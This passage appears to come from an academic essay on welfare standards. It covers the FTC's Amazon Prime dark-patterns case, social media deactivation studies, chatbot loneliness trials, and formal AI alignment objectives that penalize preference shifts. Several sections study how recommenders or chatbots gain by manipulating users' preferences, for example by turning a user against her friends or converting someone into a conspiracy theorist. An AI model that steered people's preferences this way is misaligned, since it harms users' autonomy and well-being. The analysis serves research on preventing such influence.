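The largest American case about such designs concerned Amazon Prime, a subscription costing $14.99 a month or $139 a year. In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon, alleging that it enrolled people without their knowledge and obstructed their attempts to cancel. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), the agency said that Amazon buried details of the cost and automatic renewal, labeled a button for declining "No, I don't want Free Shipping", and made people go through a long process known as "Iliad" to cancel. The judge ruled before the trial that Prime's sign-up practices had broken consumer law, according to Value Added Resource's *Amazon, FTC Agree To $2.5B Settlement In Prime "Dark Patterns" Lawsuit*.

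Amazon settled in September 2025, just after the trial began, and agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) lists other terms, including a clear button for declining Prime, a cancellation process similar to sign-up, and an independent monitor. Amazon said it had already made these changes, in some cases years earlier. It admitted no wrongdoing, according to B99.9 FM's *Amazon to pay $2.5 Billion to settle FTC case over Prime enrollment*.

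Fortune (2025) reported that about 35 million customers were affected and that the maximum refund was 51 dollars. The average refund comes to about 43 dollars, or just under three months of Prime. This average is a crude measure of lost welfare, because someone who enrolled by accident but then used the free deliveries every week may have lost nothing, while someone who paid for an unnoticed year lost 139 dollars. The FTC would have needed to know what each customer would have chosen with correct beliefs to measure the loss properly, but it could show that the enrollment was deceptive just by showing that customers hadn't understood what they were agreeing to. The case for liability therefore holds under most of the standards, but the amount owed depends on which one a court adopts.

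The settlement binds only Amazon. In October 2024 the FTC adopted a general "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required sellers to make canceling at least as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had not followed the required procedure. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, one of the laws behind the Amazon case, still requires online sellers to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. In the European Union, a directive adopted in 2023 requires traders to offer an online function for withdrawing from contracts made online, starting in June 2026. It covers only the initial withdrawal period, usually 14 days, so it doesn't help a subscriber who wants to cancel in the sixth month. Germany has required a cancellation button for online subscriptions since July 2022.

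Anyone can check whether leaving is as easy as joining by timing the two procedures, so a rule that requires this does not need a regulator to decide who ought to leave. But because the rule addresses only the procedures, it does little for a subscriber who knows she could cancel in a minute and puts it off every month. Helping her would take something stronger, such as a subscription that ends unless she renews it, which would impose a small monthly burden on everyone who wants to stay.

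## Subjective well-being and engagement-driven influence

An app designed to hold people's attention influences the choices an analyst would use to judge it. People's own reports of happiness, mood or satisfaction with life, which economists and psychologists call *subjective well-being*, may be more independent evidence. If Ana barely enjoys the last hour of autoplay and is tired the next day, her feelings could show that the app harmed her even though she chose to keep watching.

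These reports can conflict. *Momentary affect* is how good or bad a person feels at a given moment, and researchers sample it by asking people how they feel during the day. *Life satisfaction* is a judgment about life as a whole. The parent of a newborn may feel exhausted most times they are asked and still be very satisfied with life. Momentary affect seems better suited to judging an app like Ana's, because it can show that an hour was dull even if she kept watching. One evening will hardly change anyone's life satisfaction, though years of such evenings might.

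### Adding up moments

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) turned the idea into an exact standard. It distinguishes *decision utility*, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, from *experienced utility*, the pleasure or pain of living through it. Its example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he uses it. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters.

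The theory starts from *instant utility*, which is how good or bad a moment feels, with zero meaning neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The *total utility* of an episode has to satisfy three conditions. Adding a stretch of neutral time leaves it unchanged. Making any moment feel better never lowers it. And replacing one part of the episode with a part that has higher total utility always raises it. Kahneman and colleagues prove that these conditions hold exactly when total utility ranks episodes by

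$$\int v(u(t))\,dt,$$

where u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and gives zero for a neutral moment. People's reports may only put moments in order from worst to best, and v converts them into amounts that an analyst can add.

This total isn't assessed from any particular date, so it gives the present no extra weight. Tomorrow's tiredness counts as much as tonight's enjoyment. The long-run criterion gives the same result, but it requires an argument that Ana's morning plans should count for more than her evening wishes. Kahneman and colleagues think equal weighting is especially appealing for habits that bring immediate benefits and long-term harms.

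Suppose a researcher could record Ana's feelings directly, and that anything else she might do in the evening would leave her feeling neutral. She enjoys the first half hour at a rate of 8 units an hour, the second half hour at 2, and the last hour at 1. A two-hour session also leaves her slightly tired for eight hours the next day, at −0.5 units an hour. (These numbers are separate from the earlier ones, which explained her choices.)

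| Session | Enjoyment that evening | Next day | Total | Average of the evening's peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 60 minutes | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 120 minutes | 6 | −4 | 2 | 4.5 |

Well-being over the evening alone is higher with 120 minutes than with 60, but including the next day reverses the ranking. This is because the tiredness that follows the last hour is half as intense as that hour's pleasure but lasts eight times as long.

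The last column matters because people don't remember episodes by adding up moments. Kahneman and colleagues report that the average of the most intense moment and the end predicts people's later judgments well, while duration hardly matters. In one study, patients at a Toronto hospital reported their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. Their later ratings of the procedure correlated at 0.67 with the average of peak and end, but at only 0.03 with its length, which varied widely. In another study, 32 people held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a separate, longer trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 69% chose the longer one, although it only added discomfort.

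By that rule, Ana would remember the 30-minute session most fondly, since it ended while she was still enjoying herself. Judging sessions by memory could also favor the app. If the long session closed with a two-minute clip she enjoyed at a rate of 8, she would remember that session as fondly as the short one, even though the clip would add less than a quarter of a unit to her total. It is uncertain how well the rule applies to an evening of television, because the experiments covered short episodes in which people were passive and didn't experience a mix of pleasant and unpleasant moments.

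The theory has limits of its own. *Back to Kahneman* argues that it may be hard to find episodes that are fully independent of those around them and whose reports capture everything relevant. For instance, the end of a drama can change what the earlier parts meant to Ana, but her reports while watching those parts wouldn't reflect that. Kahneman and colleagues also say that their analysis applies only where a separate value judgment has made pleasure and pain a relevant standard.

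### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Several experiments have paid people to give up an app and then asked how they felt. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socializing with family and friends. They also knew less about the news and held less polarized views. Their subjective well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between people.

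Two much larger experiments followed before the 2020 presidential election. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) worked with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. They recruited people who used one of the platforms for at least 15 minutes a day. A randomly chosen 27% could earn 150 dollars by staying off it for six weeks, and the rest could earn 25 dollars by staying off for only the first week. Afterwards, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into an index.

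| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the main sample | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Change in daily time on the platform's phone app | −37 minutes | −20 minutes |
| Change in daily time on all phone apps | −9 minutes | No significant change |
| Improvement in the emotional state index | 0.060 standard deviations | 0.041 standard deviations |

The average improvement was equivalent to about 4 in every 100 people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioral therapy produce an average improvement of 0.27 standard deviations, according to a review the researchers cite. The Instagram result is also not statistically significant after a correction for the many outcomes the project measured. Among women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram, the improvement was larger, at 0.111 standard deviations. This fits public concern about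 the platform's effect on young women, but the researchers had not specified the comparison in advance.

The small average effects don't show that social media does little harm or little good, because people who left Instagram spent the time on other apps. The experiment therefore compared Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube. In Ana's example, the alternative was a neutral evening. If it were a second app that left her just as tired, switching would show no effect even if both apps were bad for her.

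The design also misses some of what experienced utility is supposed to measure, because participants reported on the previous four weeks from memory, and the colonoscopy study suggests that such memories can leave out a great deal. They also knew the experiment was about deactivation, which may have influenced their answers. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study, and everyone who enrolled was willing to deactivate for 25 dollars a week, so the results may not hold for the most attached users.

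### Wanting payment to feel better

The people in these experiments felt slightly better without the platforms, but they still wanted to be paid to leave them. In the 2018 experiment, the median user asked for about 100 dollars to give up Facebook for four weeks. Economists call this amount a person's *willingness to accept*. By the revealed-preference standard, it measures what Facebook is worth to her.

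Some users may have predicted their own feelings badly. Allcott and colleagues found that people who had spent four weeks off Facebook valued it less afterwards and continued to use it less. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, give a general reason to expect such errors. People underestimate how far they will adapt to a change, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about (the *focusing illusion*). A user asked to put a price on Facebook will think about missed messages and parties, and probably not about the ordinary evenings when she would have been doing something else.

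But the lower value could also reflect a weaker habit, which wouldn't prove that the earlier price was a mistake. Users may also want things from Facebook that don't improve their mood. The people who left knew less about the news, and someone might willingly accept more anxiety to be better informed.

Self-control problems are another explanation. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, inferred these problems from people's choices rather than their reported feelings. In a randomized experiment, temporary payments for using social media less reduced people's use even after the payments ended, which suggests that social media is habit-forming. Letting people limit their future screen time also reduced their use substantially, which suggests that they had been using their phones more than they wanted to. The researchers used an economic model of habits and temptation to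 estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

This estimate assumes, as the long-run criterion does, that the limits people set in advance are the better guide. People's reports of how they feel could test that assumption. If Ana felt better over the two days when she kept to her morning limit than when she ignored it, her experience would support the plan. If she felt worse, the limit might be too strict. In the table, her feelings support neither the morning plan of 30 minutes nor the 120 minutes she watches with autoplay.

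### Platforms that users wish away

A willingness to accept can also mislead because it takes everyone else's behavior as given. Suppose all Ana's friends discuss a series every morning. She may keep watching to avoid being left out, and still prefer that none of them had started it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, separate these attitudes. Let u(1, X) be a person's utility from using a free platform when a share X of other people use it, and let u(0, X) be her utility from staying off it. The usual measure of the platform's value to her is

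$$u(1,X)-u(0,X),$$

which compares using it with being the only one to leave. The value to her of the platform's existence is

$$u(1,X)-u(0,0),$$

which compares using it with a world where nobody does. If we set u(0, 0) to zero, and Ana's utility is −3 when she watches along with her friends and −8 when she alone doesn't, the series is worth 5 to her by the usual measure. But its existence costs her 3. The researchers call this situation a *product market trap*.

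The researchers measured both values with more than 1,000 American college students, asking about TikTok in July 2023 and Instagram in August and September. They said they might carry out some of the students' choices, including a mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university.

| Average value to a user, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment required to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
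| Payment required to leave when other participants are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount the user would pay for all participants to leave, including herself | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for all participants to leave | 60% | 46% |

Taken at face value, the TikTok figures imply that being the only student without the platform is worse than nobody having it, by an average of $79 ($55 + $24) over four weeks. Students who didn't use TikTok were willing to pay even more than users to have it switched off. The same procedure gave navigation apps a large positive value, so it doesn't make every product look harmful. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who wished a platform didn't exist why they still used it, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

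These choices do not conflict. A student can refuse to quit TikTok by herself and pay for everyone to quit without reversing a preference, so Bernheim and Rangel's relation P* can rank her options. The ordinary measure goes wrong because it leaves out the choice of a campus without TikTok. Choice-based standards can therefore detect some harms from engagement, if researchers offer choices that the market does not.

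The evidence is less firm than the signs of the averages suggest. Only about half of the students who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those asked about Instagram put the chance of a mass deactivation at around 45%. The answers also depend on the question. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later policy brief on the same data, reports that only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, although 60% had been willing to pay for a four-week shutdown on their campus. Among Instagram users, 57% said they would prefer a world without it, and 46% had been willing to pay for the shutdown. A month's break on one campus differs from a world without the platform, but that doesn't explain why the gap would run in opposite directions for TikTok and Instagram.

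Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that their results help to reconcile the high value people put on social media with the evidence that it harms them, but the results do so only in part. The deactivation experiments removed individuals while their friends stayed. The trap should make leaving painful in that situation, yet the people who left reported feeling slightly better. Either they had overestimated how much they would miss, or they had mainly feared losing something other than a good mood. The trap fits better with a study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, which found that Facebook worsened students' mental health when it arrived at whole colleges in 2004 and 2005.

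### Trials of chatbots

A chatbot can hold a person's attention by being good company, which may benefit them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to a chatbot designed as a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. People underestimated how much it would help, so choosing to stay away for that reason would have been a mistake.

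Short-term relief is weak evidence of how a chatbot affects people who use it every day. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The voices at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and emotional dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce dependence.

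In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This result bears most directly on engagement, but it is also the weakest, because participants chose how much to chat. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may chat more. The trial also can't show the effect of having a chatbot at all, since every group had one. A deactivation experiment like those on Facebook would come closer to measuring that effect, if researchers also recorded what people did with the time they would have spent chatting.

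Loneliness and dependence are also different outcomes. A person who feels less lonely because of a chatbot, but would be distressed to lose it, does well on momentary affect as long as the service continues. People also depend on insulin, and that is not considered a harm. To treat dependence on a chatbot as a harm, an analyst has to either show that it leads to bad feelings later, for example when the company changes or withdraws the chatbot, or appeal to something other than feelings, such as the value of having friends.

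### Whether people want to be happy

Even a perfect measure of feelings might not measure what people care about. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues gave people hypothetical choices, such as one between a better-paid job and a job that leaves more time for sleep. They asked which option people would choose and which they thought would give them higher subjective well-being. The answers usually matched, but they differed in systematic ways. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped explain people's choices even after the researchers accounted for predicted well-being.

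These were predictions about imagined choices, so they don't show that people would give up much happiness in practice. But they make it hard to dismiss every gap between choice and happiness as an error. If Ana spends an evening watching a war documentary on an app and feels sad for two days, the film counts against the app under a standard based on feelings. But she might reasonably say that she wanted to understand the war, and an analyst who overruled her would be replacing her goal with a different one.

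Bernheim opposes using measured well-being as a general standard because he thinks it runs into serious conceptual difficulties. Yet his example of the man who splits a prize to avoid guilt gives a reason to try it. The man's choices can't reveal whether he would be happier with an imposed split, but asking him how he felt after each split could. The obvious obstacle is that experience is private, as Bernheim emphasizes. Kahneman and colleagues argue that loudness and warmth are just as private, and that psychologists measure them successfully because people's reports vary with the physical stimulus in similar ways. They also found that when an observer estimated patients' discomfort during a colonoscopy, the peak and end of those estimates predicted the patients' own later judgments, with a correlation of 0.71.

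That reply works best for sensations such as pain. Ana's evening may combine suspense, affection for the characters and some guilt about the time, and to rate it with one number she has to decide how much each counts. That decision is a judgment about what matters, and she makes it in response to a question someone else framed, so her answers can be unreliable for the same reason her choices were.

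### Comparing answers on a scale

Average happiness is also hard to compare across groups. A person who says she is "very happy" puts herself above "fairly happy", but her answer doesn't show how far above. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that ranking two groups by average happiness therefore requires strong assumptions about how happiness is distributed, and that changing those assumptions can reverse many well-known findings.

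Suppose that without an app, 10% of people report low happiness, 80% medium and 10% high. With the app, the shares are 30%, 40% and 30%. If low, medium and high are scored 0, 1 and 2, the average is 1 in both cases. If high happiness is much better than medium, say with scores of 0, 1 and 5, the average is 1.3 without the app and 1.9 with it. If low happiness is much worse than medium, say with scores of 0, 4 and 5, the average is 3.7 without the app and 3.1 with it. Whether the app appears to raise or lower average happiness therefore depends on the scores assigned to the answers.

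The problem is less serious when everyone moves in the same direction. If leaving Facebook only moved people from "sometimes" happy to "often", that would count as a gain however the answers were spaced, at least if people who give the same answer are equally happy. Bond and Lang stress that they may not be, and that the data cannot show a change within a category.

Ana's total depends on the same assumption, which enters through the function v. If the mild tiredness she reports as −0.5 is really −0.1 an hour, the next day subtracts 0.8 units from her total instead of 4. The two-hour session then totals 5.2, slightly more than the 5 units from an hour, and the verdict on autoplay changes. This imprecision matters because the harm people attribute to such apps is typically a small discomfort spread over many hours.

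### Influence on the reports

Adaptation raises a different doubt. If people get used to a change, their reports return toward the earlier level, and a study of five or six weeks may measure them before or after this happens. Kahneman and Sugden treat people's failure to foresee adaptation as a reason to rely on experience instead of preference. But people can also adapt to a loss. Someone who has gradually stopped seeing her friends may feel much as she did before, and by a standard based only on her feelings, she would have lost nothing.

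An influence can also change how a person rates an experience without changing the experience itself. An app that asks Ana to rate her evening just after an exciting final scene will get a higher rating than a researcher who calls the next afternoon. A user may rate a warm chatbot generously because criticizing it feels rude. A company that trains its systems on such ratings would reward these effects along with any real improvement. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking at random times, through someone other than the company, and about the whole day.

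Better timing of the reports doesn't help when the influence changes the feelings being reported. Suppose a chatbot gradually convinces Ana that her friends don't understand her, so she comes to enjoy its company more and theirs less. Her honest reports of how she felt each hour would then suggest that she should spend more time with the chatbot, even if what it told her about her friends was false.

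## The welfare standards inside formal penalties on preference change

A chatbot that turns Ana against her friends changes what she chooses and how she feels, so neither gives an independent measure of the harm. Some AI researchers have tried to prevent this kind of influence through the objective that a system maximizes. They might, for example, subtract points when a user's preferences move away from where they started. But they also have to set a standard of welfare by specifying which preferences earn points: those Ana had before she met the chatbot, those she has now, or those she would have had without it.

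### Processes in which evaluations change

The usual model of an AI system that acts over time is the *Markov decision process*. At each step, the system takes an action, moves to a new state and collects a reward, and a single fixed reward function represents what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends this model to people whose evaluations change. Its *dynamic-reward* process adds a set of cognitive states θ, which cover preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how a person evaluates what the system does. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ. The system's action can change both the world state s and the cognitive state θ.

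Every evaluation applies to every event, including events that would happen after the person had changed. The score of a plan π over H steps, according to evaluation θ, is

$$EU_\theta(\pi)=\text{the average of }\;R_\theta(1)+R_\theta(2)+\dots+R_\theta(H)\;\text{ under plan }\pi,$$

where R_θ(k) is the reward that evaluation θ gives to what happens at step k.

Carroll and colleagues call a process *normatively ambiguous* if no plan gets the highest score from every evaluation the person could come to have.

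In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his original views once the system stops showing them.

| Score per step | System leaves Bob alone | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original evaluation | 10 | −100 |
| His evaluation as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

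The original Bob never wants to see this material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, but the converted Bob always wants to see it. Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob would give at each step, based on his views at that step. Showing him the theories gets a score of −100 at the first step, while he still has his original views, and 100 at every later step. Over three steps, converting him totals 100 points and leaving him alone totals 30. Over two steps, leaving him alone would be better, by 20 points to zero.

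Even if the numbers are right, concluding that Bob is better off converted assumes that a point means the same to both versions of him. Letting each version adjust his scores to get his way wouldn't help either. Over ten steps, the original Bob could prevent his conversion only by scoring the first exposure below −800, and the converted Bob could respond by raising his own scores. Carroll and colleagues note that this contest would never settle.

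Carroll and colleagues also give an example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and lying on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She scores a nudge at −100 while she is tired, but once she is energized she scores it at 100 and wishes the trainer would always nudge her. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but not to convert Bob. A formula that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike. A fuller description of each case might separate them, as they acknowledge, but the designers would have to know which further facts matter.

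### Eight objectives and the standards they resemble

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such processes. The table gives the plan each recommends for Bob if he starts with his original views and the system runs for at least three steps. The last column is an interpretation in the terms of behavioral welfare economics.

| Objective | Evaluation that scores each step | Plan for Bob | Similar welfare standard |
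|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one he has at that step | Convert him | Experienced utility, if the scores measure feelings |
| Final reward | The one he has at the end | Convert him | Satisfaction in hindsight |
| Initial reward | The one he had at the start | Leave him alone | The earlier self's preferences |
| Natural-shifts reward | The one he would have had at that step if the system had done nothing | Leave him alone | Preferences under an inaction baseline |
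| Constrained real-time reward | The one he has at that step, but only plans that leave the course of his evaluations unchanged are allowed | Leave him alone | Experienced utility, limited by an inaction baseline |
| Myopic reward | His present one, looking only one step ahead | Leave him alone | Revealed preference at the moment of choice |
| Privileged reward | One that the designers select | Depends on their selection | Debiased or reflective preference |
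| ParetoUD | All of them, each compared with inaction | Leave him alone | Agreement across selves |

Carroll and colleagues themselves link privileged reward to research on correcting cognitive biases and to philosophers' ideal observers, who know all the facts and judge calmly. They also compare initial reward with a theory that the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed, under which a person should act on her present aims and give her future aims no special weight.

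Final reward restricts influence the least, because it allows anything to be done to the original Bob as long as the Bob who remains at the end approves. It favors converting him even if there is only one step. Real-time reward counts the original Bob's objection, but it can favor a change that a person rejects both before and after it happens. Suppose he scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 beforehand, and at 25 and 20 afterwards. He prefers inaction both times. Yet over two steps, inaction throughout earns 10 points, while influence followed by inaction earns 0 + 25 = 25, because the influence raised all his scores. A chatbot that made its users easier to please would score well on this objective for the same reason.

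A system that maximizes initial reward can still have reason to alter a person's later evaluations, even though its objective doesn't count them. In an example adapted from Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximizes his initial evaluation pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he loses 10 points a step by his later evaluation. The result also depends on when the system learns the evaluation. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he happens to recover, it will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*.

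Myopic reward removes the incentive for influence whose benefits come later, but not for influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, attracts more readers today and leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations tomorrow, and a system that optimizes only one step ahead doesn't account for the disillusionment. A longer horizon fixes this but restores the incentive for influence with delayed benefits. For irreversible changes, Carroll and colleagues prove that over a long enough period, real-time reward favors influence whenever the changed person's average score per step would be higher than the best average available without the change.

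These are toy examples with made-up numbers. They prove that each objective can go wrong, but not how often it would in practice.

### A penalty in a simulated recommender

Penalties on preference change combine several of these objectives. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, designed one for systems that select videos, posts or products. They represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers u_t and an item's features as another list x_t, so that u_t · x_t is the value she gets from engaging with the item. They then pick some changes in preference that they consider reasonably safe, and measure how far the recommender has moved her from them by

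$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[u_t\cdot x_t-u_t^{\text{safe}}\cdot x_t\right].$$

This penalty compares how much she now values the items she chose with how much she would have valued them if her preferences had followed the safe course. A large shift in taste adds no penalty if she would have valued those items just as much without it.

The researchers use two safe courses for a user's preferences. In one, her initial preferences never change. In the other, they develop as they would have with a recommender that showed her items at random, which the researchers call *natural preference shifts*. Ideally, they say, "natural" would mean how a person's preferences would evolve if she could take in all the available content and had full control over the process, and random recommendations are a practical substitute for this.

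If a designer subtracts one-third of each distance from the user's engagement, the objective becomes

$$\frac13\sum_t\mathbb{E}\left[u_t\cdot x_t+u_0\cdot x_t+u_t^{\text{rnd}}\cdot x_t\right],$$

where u₀ stands for her initial preferences and u^rnd for those she would have had with random recommendations. The penalized objective is therefore an average of real-time, initial and natural-shifts reward. The experiments gave the three parts equal weight in this way. The researchers describe the mixture as hedging their bets about what a change in preference is worth.

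Suppose Ana values a documentary at 5 and a thriller at 2, and would keep these tastes if her recommendations were random. An app that could raise her taste for thrillers to 8 would get more engagement by showing her thrillers. With the penalty, a thriller scores (8 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4 and a documentary scores 5, so the app keeps showing her documentaries. But if the app could raise her taste for thrillers above 11, thrillers would score higher despite the penalty.

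The researchers tested the penalty on simulated users because nobody can observe real people's preferences directly. Following a rule adapted from an economic model by Bernheim and colleagues, the users' preferences drifted toward whatever the users expected to be easier to satisfy. The researchers also made users with certain tastes behave more predictably, so that a recommender could gain by shifting people toward those tastes. The table gives average totals over a series of interactions for recommenders that optimized for the next step or for the long run.

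| Value of the chosen items | One step, no penalty | Long run, no penalty | One step, penalty | Long run, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-run recommender got the most engagement by steering users into one region of taste, where they chose items that had no value by their initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but also reduced engagement by about 30%, which the researchers call slight, though a company might disagree. The penalized recommender's high sum of 16.05 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the recommender was trained to optimize that sum. The result shows that a system can learn to satisfy the penalty, but not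 whether the sum measures anyone's welfare.

A real company would have to estimate preferences from what people click on, so the researchers trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of recommendations and choices, then trained new recommenders inside that model. The penalized recommender still satisfied users' true preferences far better, with a sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36 for the unpenalized one. But the model estimated the unpenalized recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. It ranked the two correctly but greatly underestimated the harm, in a test where the researchers already knew how the simulated users made choices.

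### Removing the reward for changing someone

Farquhar and colleagues took a related approach in 2022 with *path-specific objectives*. An action can raise a system's score by several routes, and the designer tries to block the one that runs through the person's preferences, so that the system can earn points by giving people what they want but not by changing what they want. Carroll and colleagues class this approach with natural-shifts reward because it scores results by the preferences a person would have had anyway.

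In Ana's case, measured against a 30-minute session, 60 minutes is worth 1 unit by her neutral evening evaluation and 120 minutes is worth −0.5. If autoplay lowers the weight she gives to tomorrow (β = ¼), 120 minutes is worth 2.5 + 0.75 = 3.25 by her evaluation while it is on. An app that scores each evening by her evaluation at the time will choose autoplay, which scores 3.25 instead of 1. An app that always uses her neutral evaluation has no incentive to turn autoplay on, because autoplay scores −0.5 and the neutral prompt scores 1.

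Blocking this route doesn't stop the system from changing people by accident. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system rewarded only for behaving randomly, which gains nothing by altering anyone's preferences but may alter them anyway. They therefore use a broader test, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every plan that maximizes it makes the person's evaluations develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. Natural-shifts reward creates such an incentive in Derek's case. He would go on dreaming of poetry if the system did nothing, so the system scores his life by that dream and pushes him into a career that makes him hate it.

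### What counts as doing nothing

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' attempt to allow good influence without having to say which influence is legitimate. A plan is *unambiguously desirable* (the UD in the name) if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{inaction}})\quad\text{for every evaluation }\theta\text{ the person could come to have.}$$

Among the plans that pass, the objective selects one that no other passing plan beats on one evaluation without doing worse on another. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The stuck Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but all three rank staying stuck last. The system may therefore encourage either career.

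The condition extends the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's test for nudges. L. A. Paul and Sunstein had suggested that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgment afterwards. Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could itself produce the favorable judgment, so he required approval both before and after. The condition is also close to Bernheim and Rangel's relation P*. If each frame is treated as a separate self, P* ranks one option above another only if all the selves agree. The main difference is that ParetoUD compares everything with inaction, while P* has no baseline.

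That difference decides the outcome for Ana. Suppose inaction means the neutral evening prompt, after which she watches for 60 minutes. Turning autoplay on would lead to 120 minutes, which is worse than 60 by her morning and neutral evening rankings. Locking the app at 30 minutes would be worse by her neutral evening and autoplay rankings. ParetoUD forbids both changes, so the system must leave the prompt alone. Now suppose inaction means leaving on autoplay that came with the app. Switching it off would cut her session from 120 minutes to 60, which is better by two of her rankings but worse by the one she has under autoplay, so ParetoUD forbids the system to switch it off.

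The same thing happens whenever inaction leads to the outcome that at least one evaluation ranks strictly first, because every alternative is worse by that evaluation. So once a frame that makes people prefer what it gives them becomes the baseline, the rule blocks any move away from it. The rule also gets stricter as systems become more persuasive, because each additional taste a system could induce adds an evaluation that can rule out an action, even if the system never induces that taste.

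An analyst could avoid this by pruning Ana's autoplay evaluation, as Bernheim and Rangel prune suspect choices. With autoplay as the baseline, the system could then reduce her session from 120 minutes to 60 or 30, since both are better than 120 under her two remaining rankings. But the analyst would need a reason to prune that evaluation rather than one of the others, and ParetoUD was supposed to work without such judgments.

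There is also no obvious way to choose the baseline. Researchers who study how social media platforms amplify content have compared recommendation algorithms with a chronological feed, other algorithms, random recommendations and no platform at all. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a recommender based on readers' votes would probably show it, but they concede that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. The choice is even harder for an app that people have used for years, because it may already have shaped the tastes they would have if it did nothing new today.

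The simulated recommender had the same problem in a milder form. Its users' tastes still drifted under random recommendations, toward a region opposite to the one the other recommenders led them to. Random recommendations also depend on what is in the catalog. If a company fills its catalog with thrillers, more of its users may "naturally" come to like thrillers.

### Why a penalty on all change blocks education and therapy

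People go to teachers and therapists partly in order to change. A tutor may succeed because a student comes to enjoy mathematics, and a therapist because a patient stops valuing the habits that kept her unwell. Constrained real-time reward rules out both changes if they wouldn't have happened anyway. Initial reward can do worse. If a person initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, a chatbot that maximizes reward by that person's initial preferences would encourage those patterns.

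A softer penalty doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a patient values an evening at home at 5 and an evening with friends at 2, and therapy could raise the value of seeing friends to 8. These values are the same as those in the example of Ana's documentaries and thrillers, so the penalty discourages the therapist as much as the app. A penalty weak enough to allow the therapy would also allow the app's influence.

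ParetoUD does better with a patient who already wants to change. If she scores recovery above her present life, and would still do so afterwards, the therapy can pass. The therapy fails if she currently prefers to stay at home, even if she would be grateful for it later. That may be the right result for an adult who has refused treatment, but it is less attractive for a child who doesn't want to learn to read.

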